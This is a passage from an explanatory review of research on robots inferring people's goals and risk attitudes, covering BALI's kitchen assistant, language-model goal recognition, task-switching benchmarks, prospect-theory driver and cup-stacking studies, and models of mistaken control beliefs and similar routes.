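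In the open version of the test, the robot didn't have the list of recipes. The table shows how many extra steps it caused and how often the right dish was its first guess or among its top three:

| Method | Extra steps | First guess correct | In top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone, small | 13.09 | 56% | 87% |
| Language model alone, large | 11.40 | 45% | 75% |
| Actions only | 11.75 | 50% | 87% |
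| GOOD | 13.44 | 57% | 90% |
| BALI without questions | 4.90 | 58% | 98% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.10 | 75% | 99% |
| BALI with questions, large model | 3.12 | 79% | 99% |

Without questions, BALI's first guess was hardly better than GOOD's, but BALI caused only slightly more than a third as many extra steps. Much of this is probably because BALI plans for several plausible dishes at once, so the robot can help before it knows which one is right. Asking questions, about two per session, improved BALI's first guess considerably.

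One reported result is hard to reconcile with the others. With questions, BALI's last wrong guess reportedly came 6–7% of the way through a session. That would make it right at least 93% of the time, but its top guess was right only 75–79% of the time. The 6–7% figure may count a guess as correct if the dish is among the top three.

In the closed version, the robot had the list of 30 recipes. When BALI could ask questions, it caused 1.64 extra steps. When it also had a policy bank, it caused none, and its first guess was right 95% of the time. BALI therefore still did worse without the list, although it did much better than the other methods did without one.

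The researchers also ran three trials with a physical robot and members of their group who hadn't worked on the project. One participant asked for something healthy and began a vegetable salad. The robot asked whether she would use the pan or the bowl. Her answer, "The bowl", led it to the salad, though she marked one of its later steps as a mistake. In another trial, the robot started blending a smoothie before all the ingredients were ready. The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to work out each step.

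### Does an open list solve the problem?

Using a language model to suggest goals makes the goal set much larger and lets it change during the task. If the right dish is missing at first, the model may add it after the cook's next action, which a robot with a fixed list could never do. But the robot can still choose only among dishes the model has suggested, so the right dish can still be missing because the model didn't generate it, rather than because a designer forgot it.

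BALI's test does little to expose that weakness. The correct dish was always one of 30 ordinary recipes, which a language model should suggest readily, and the ingredients, appliances and kinds of action were fixed in advance. A dish improvised from leftovers would be a harder test.

A model also has to update its estimate of the goal as evidence arrives, and some do this badly. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on puzzles about stacking blocks or delivering packages. Each model received a list of possible goals and some of the actions from a plan. An answer was counted as correct if the true goal was among those the model rated most likely.

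GPT-4o was correct 44% of the time after seeing a tenth of the actions and 45% after seeing all of them, so the extra evidence barely improved its accuracy. GPT-5.4 improved from 47% to 79%, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B from 67% to 97%. A conventional program that checks off the steps each goal requires went from 45% to 99%. GPT-OSS-20B's starting score was high partly because it hedged, naming nearly five goals as equally likely on average. The models also had to give their scores before explaining them, which may have lowered the accuracy of some.

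These puzzles contained no goal switches, but a model that barely responds to new actions is unlikely to detect one. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) instead combines a language model with an explicit Bayesian calculation. The language model suggests goals a person might have and actions she might take next, and estimates how likely each action would be under each goal. The Bayesian calculation then updates the probability of each goal as she acts. This should make the robot respond more consistently to evidence, but the robot can't assign any probability to a goal that the language model never suggests.

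BALI assumes that the cook's goal stays fixed, and Ghose and colleagues leave changing goals to future work. Its language model keeps a short summary of the session so that the robot doesn't overreact to one ambiguous action. This could make the robot slower to detect a switch, because one odd action may be the first sign that the cook has changed her mind.

The robot can ask the cook what she is making, but it does so only when its uncertainty is high enough. In the smoothie example with Δ at zero, the robot still assigns a 99.6% probability to the smoothie after the first parfait action. Its uncertainty is only 4% of the maximum, so it would not ask. With Δ at 0.1, its uncertainty is 95% of the maximum, and it would ask about the recipe at the right time. Combining BALI's questions with a belief that allows for switches therefore looks promising, but neither study tests it.

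### When the robot knows about the switch

Even a direct announcement may not be enough, because a robot also has to abandon what it is doing. *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation with 13 versions of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into arm movements. The robots succeeded at 95.8% of the original object-handling tasks. When a new instruction partway through changed which object to handle, they succeeded only 1.6% of the time.

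These robots didn't have to infer anything about the person's goal. They often finished the original task before starting the new one. Their response also depended on the arm's position when the instruction changed. A simple script that opened the gripper and moved the arm back before continuing raised success from 2% to 38% for one model and from 8% to 48% for another. The script could disturb nearby objects, and a robot holding a full glass would need a gentler way to let go.

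Other designs may handle such changes better. *MotorMind* (2026) describes a robot controlled by a general-purpose vision-language model that chooses actions based on the latest camera images. The robot succeeded in 60% of trials in which the instruction changed during the task. This doesn't show that it would outperform the 13 models on their tasks, which were different, but it suggests that robots that follow written instructions can be more flexible than those models were.

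## A driver at a yellow light who weighs risk differently from the model

A robot can know what someone wants and what her options are, and still mispredict what she will do because it has the wrong rule for how people choose. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) studied a robot car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. An oncoming driver's light has just turned yellow. The robot car can turn safely if she stops, but turning would cause a collision if she accelerates.

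In the study's version of this scene, the driver is returning a rental car. Stopping makes her late, which costs her a fee, and running a red light costs her a $500 ticket. The robot's list of goals is complete, but she may not weigh the ticket against the fee as the robot's model predicts.

### Why no β can predict the second-best option

When an action has several possible outcomes, the noisily rational model scores it by its expected reward, which is the average of the outcomes' rewards weighted by their probabilities. At any β above zero, the action with the highest expected reward gets the highest probability, and at β = 0 all actions tie. Lowering β reduces the probability that the driver takes the best option, but never makes a worse option more likely than the best one, so with two options the worse one can't get more than 50%.

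Kwon and colleagues give the example of choosing between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, yet people tend to take the $100. A robot using the noisily rational model would predict that they take it at most half the time.

### Bending the rewards and the odds

The researchers' alternative comes from cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992 to describe how people choose under risk. It replaces each reward R with a subjective value:

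v(R) = R^α for gains, and −λ(−R)^η for losses

When α and η are below 1, an extra dollar matters less the more dollars are already at stake. When λ is above 1, losses count for more than gains of the same size. The theory also replaces each probability with a weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The formula for losses is the same, with δ in place of γ. When these parameters are moderately below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. With more than two outcomes, the theory applies w to cumulative probabilities, from the best gain or the worst loss inwards. The robot then puts the weighted sum of values into the usual exponential formula, so the risk-aware model still has a β.

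*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists Tversky and Kahneman's estimates as α = η = 0.88, λ = 2.25, γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69. With these, the sure $100 has a value of 57.5. The $130 has a value of 72.5, but its 80% chance gets a weight of only 0.607, so the gamble is worth 44.0. The prize would have to exceed about $176 for the gamble to be the better choice.

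The table gives the calculated probability that someone takes the gamble. The two models measure reward in different units, so the same β doesn't mean quite the same thing in both columns.

| β | Noisily rational | Risk-aware |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 51% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 21% |
| 1 | 98% | 0.0001% |

The driver gives a 5% chance of a red light a weight of about 11%, so she would stop whenever the late fee is below about $41, even though accelerating costs less on average once the fee is above $25.

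### Thirty drivers choose on a screen

Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people online whether they would stop or accelerate at a yellow light. In the high-risk condition the light turned red 95% of the time, so stopping was the better choice. In the low-risk condition it turned red 5% of the time, and accelerating was better. Some questions stated the probability, some gave it as a record of earlier cars (for example, the light had turned red for 19 of 380), and some left people to guess. People answered once with an eight-second limit and once without.

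Most people chose to stop in every condition, including the low-risk one. When one option was much better than the other, they picked it 93% of the time, so they were not choosing carelessly.

The researchers fitted both models to the answers and compared the predicted proportions with the actual ones, using the logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (lower is closer). Across all conditions, the risk-aware model scored −5.7 and the noisily rational model −3.3 (p < 0.001). The advantage came entirely from the low-risk condition. At high risk, where most people made the better choice, the two models did equally well (p = 0.67).

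These p-values are weak evidence about whether another group of drivers would choose the same way, because they appear to compare sampled sets of model parameters rather than people. The researchers drew 30 such samples, and their later online test had 50 participants but only 29 degrees of freedom, which matches 30 samples.

The noisily rational model wrongly expected the drivers in the study to accelerate. This is the less dangerous error, because a robot car using the model would have waited for cars that were going to stop. A crash becomes likely when the robot expects a driver to stop and she speeds up. The study examined that case only with simulated drivers, who accelerated although the light usually turned red. The risk-aware model fitted those drivers better too.

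### Stacking cups with a robot arm

In the second task, a person and a robot arm built a tower from five cups. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one took less work and earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time and earned nothing. Its expected score was 21 points, so the noisily rational model predicted that people would be slightly more likely to choose it.

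In an online survey, fifty people watched five videos of each kind of tower, in which only one unstable tower stayed up, and then chose a tower. Most preferred the stable one. The risk-aware model scored −8.7 and the noisily rational model −1.3, where lower is better. On the Stanford AI Lab blog, the researchers report that 84% of people chose the stable tower in preliminary studies. The noisily rational model did about as well as a 50–50 forecast, which would score about −1.4 on an 84–16 split.

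However, the researchers fitted each model to the same answers it then had to match. The risk-aware model has enough free parameters to reproduce almost any split between two towers, so a near-perfect score was likely. Tversky and Kahneman's own parameter values would have wrongly predicted a preference for the unstable tower, because they inflate its 20% chance of success to 26%, which makes it worth 15.7 and the stable tower 14.0. The theory allows for a preference for the stable tower, but the robot needed data from this task to predict it.

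A maze game in the paper's appendix, played by 17 people, is a better check. The researchers fitted both models to each person's moves in one maze and tested them on another, where the risk-aware model did better (p < 0.05). In the test maze, 12 people gave up a guaranteed 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth 1.25 on average. But 15 people settled for about 0.9 points to avoid a 5% chance of losing 10, although the riskier road was worth more on average. At least ten people must have done both, which overweighting rare events can explain but a general dislike of risk cannot.

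Ten people then built towers with a real Fetch arm. Each had ten practice rounds, then one recorded round with each model. They built the stable tower 75% of the time. With the noisily rational model, the arm often reached for the cup the person wanted and had to back off. With the risk-aware model, the pair finished sooner (p < 0.05) and the arm travelled a shorter distance. The researchers used the shorter distance as a sign of safety because interference forced the arm to replan.

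They report that second difference as significant too, but a t value of 2.24 with nine degrees of freedom gives a two-sided p of about 0.052. Participants rated the team as more efficient with the risk-aware model (p < 0.05), but their preference for working with it was not quite significant. Ratings of how well the robot understood and predicted them did not differ significantly.

### Newer tests

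A physical test gives the theory less support. In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) had ten people hold the handle of a robot and try to reach a target 25 cm away within half a second. On each trial the robot either helped or pushed the handle sideways, and a screen showed the chance of a push, from 10% to 90%. Participants could relax or brace in advance. Bracing took effort because the researchers had set the push at 80% of the force each person could hold for three seconds.

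Five participants braced almost regardless of the odds. One explained that they trusted themselves more than the robot. The other five weighed effort against risk. They typically braced in fewer than 10% of trials when the chance of a push was 10%, and more than half of them braced in over 90% of trials when it was 90%.

The effort of bracing could also explain this second pattern, which Lin and colleagues interpret as a distorted sense of probability. If bracing is tiring, someone who takes the odds at face value should rarely brace against an unlikely push and nearly always brace against a likely one.

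Prospect theory also fitted the choices about as well as an ordinary logistic curve did. The noisily rational model predicts that curve for people who weigh effort against risk, once it includes a penalty for effort. The fitted weighting parameters changed considerably with the starting values of the fitting program, and the researchers say they cannot claim that prospect theory is the best model for this task.

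*Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* (Smith and Zhang, 2025) reports that an agent coordinates better with a simulated risk-sensitive partner when it models the partner's unknown attitude to risk than when it assumes the partner is rational.

Tung and colleagues studied robots that learn what people want by asking them to compare actions with uncertain results, such as ways of moving through a crowd. Someone who overweights the small chance of a collision will choose very cautious actions, and a learner that assumes she weighs the odds accurately may conclude that she cares more about collisions than she does. When the simulated users followed prospect theory, a learner that used it chose better actions in new scenes than one that assumed they weighed outcomes by expected reward. When the users did weigh outcomes by expected reward, the simpler learner did better because prospect theory's extra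 parameters made learning less efficient.

### People who misjudge their controls

Sometimes people choose sensibly given their beliefs but are wrong about what their actions will do. Someone who thinks a craft stops when she releases a key will keep pressing until she reaches her target, then slide past it. A robot that assumes she understands the controls might infer that she was heading somewhere beyond the target.

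*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) keeps the noisily rational formula but calculates Q from the effects the person expects their actions to have, instead of the real ones. Its program observes someone attempting tasks with known goals and searches for the beliefs about the controls that make those attempts most likely. In a simulation in the paper's appendix, arrow keys changed a point's acceleration, but a simulated user acted as if they set its speed. The program correctly inferred that the user believed there was no inertia.

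Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They played as though the game ran more slowly than it did, and often crashed. To help them, the program used that belief to work out where the player expected each key press to send the craft, then fired whichever thruster would best take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

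The help also slowed the craft by 30% on average. Reddy and colleagues compared it only with no help, so weakening the thrusters might have produced part of the benefit.

The program needs several tasks with known goals, because with only one, any key press could be explained by assuming that the player expected it to take her straight to the target. The study used nine landing sites, which ruled out such explanations. In a simulated grid world, a competing program that had to learn the person's goals and beliefs at the same time did much worse than one that learned the beliefs first.

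### Routes that are nearly the same

The noisily rational model also goes wrong when many of the available paths are near-copies of each other, as it did in the online route choice that Bobu and colleagues ran. Their alternative, called LESS, divides each path's score by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(path) ∝ exp(reward of path) / (total similarity of path to all paths)

When there is one route on the left and three near-identical routes on the right, all equally good, LESS gives each right-hand route a third of the left route's weight. The left route then has a probability of one half, compared with a quarter under the noisily rational model. In the online test, 41% of people went left. LESS predicted 47.5%, which was much closer than the noisily rational model's prediction. People also favoured one of the three right-hand routes, which neither model predicted.

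The same crowding affects what a robot learns from a demonstration. If the demonstrated path resembles many others, a robot using the noisily rational model learns too little from it, because many alternatives would have done as well. If the path goes through an unusual gap, the robot learns too much. Bobu and colleagues simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations under each rule, noisily rational and LESS. The robot inferred preferences best when its model matched the rule that had produced the demonstrations (p < 0.001 for both rules), so LESS did worse than the noisily rational model when the simulated people were noisily rational.

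In a test with a real robot arm and 12 people, the researchers could not check accuracy because they didn't know anyone's true preferences. Instead, they checked consistency by comparing each demonstration with ten different random samples of possible paths. In a task about keeping a mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent answers than the noisily rational model with samples of up to 100 paths, but not with 300 or more. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, LESS was less consistent. The researchers suggest that a few unusual paths dominate the noisily rational model's inference, which makes its answer steady whether or not it is right.

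### A richer model or less confidence

A robot that estimates β would respond to the cup stackers by lowering it towards zero. That response helped the quadcopters in earlier cases, because a vaguer forecast led them to leave more room. But the arm has to choose a cup to reach for, and a 50–50 forecast gives it no reason to prefer one. The risk-aware model can predict that a stacker will probably build the stable tower, so the arm can pick up a cup that helps.

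A richer model may make less difference for the car waiting to turn left. If it raises the probability that the driver will stop from 50% to 80%, the car should still wait, because a 20% chance of a collision is far too high.

The richer model also needs more information. Kwon and colleagues note that their robot needs the rewards and probabilities the person faces, and that the extra parameters could overfit with too little data. A robot car doesn't have data on a stranger's late fee. A single choice also isn't enough to identify the cause of a bias. Someone might take the sure $100 because larger sums matter less to her (α = 0.8, with undistorted odds) or because she distrusts the 80% (γ = 0.61, with α = 1). In the first case she would build the stable tower, and in the second the unstable one.

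If the person has a goal that the richer model doesn't include, the model can mistake it for a bias. Suppose the late fee is $50 and the risk of a red light is 5%. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values, the model predicts that the driver will accelerate. She stops, because she wants to let a passenger out at the corner. The model can explain this by lowering δ from 0.69 to 0.6, which gives a 5% risk a weight of 13%. It then fits her behaviour well, but it also predicts that she will stop at the next yellow light, after the passenger has gone. A robot that lowered β instead would also miss the reason she stopped, but it would not use a false trait to predict her next move.

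A robot could keep both kinds of model and weight them by how well they predict new choices, with a low-β version of the simple model as a fallback. The risk-aware model would gain weight only if the same bias kept explaining the driver's choices in different situations, and one stop for a passenger could not show that. Kwon and colleagues compared their model with a noisily rational one that had a fitted β, but not with a robot that adjusts β as it watches someone or one that combines both kinds of model.
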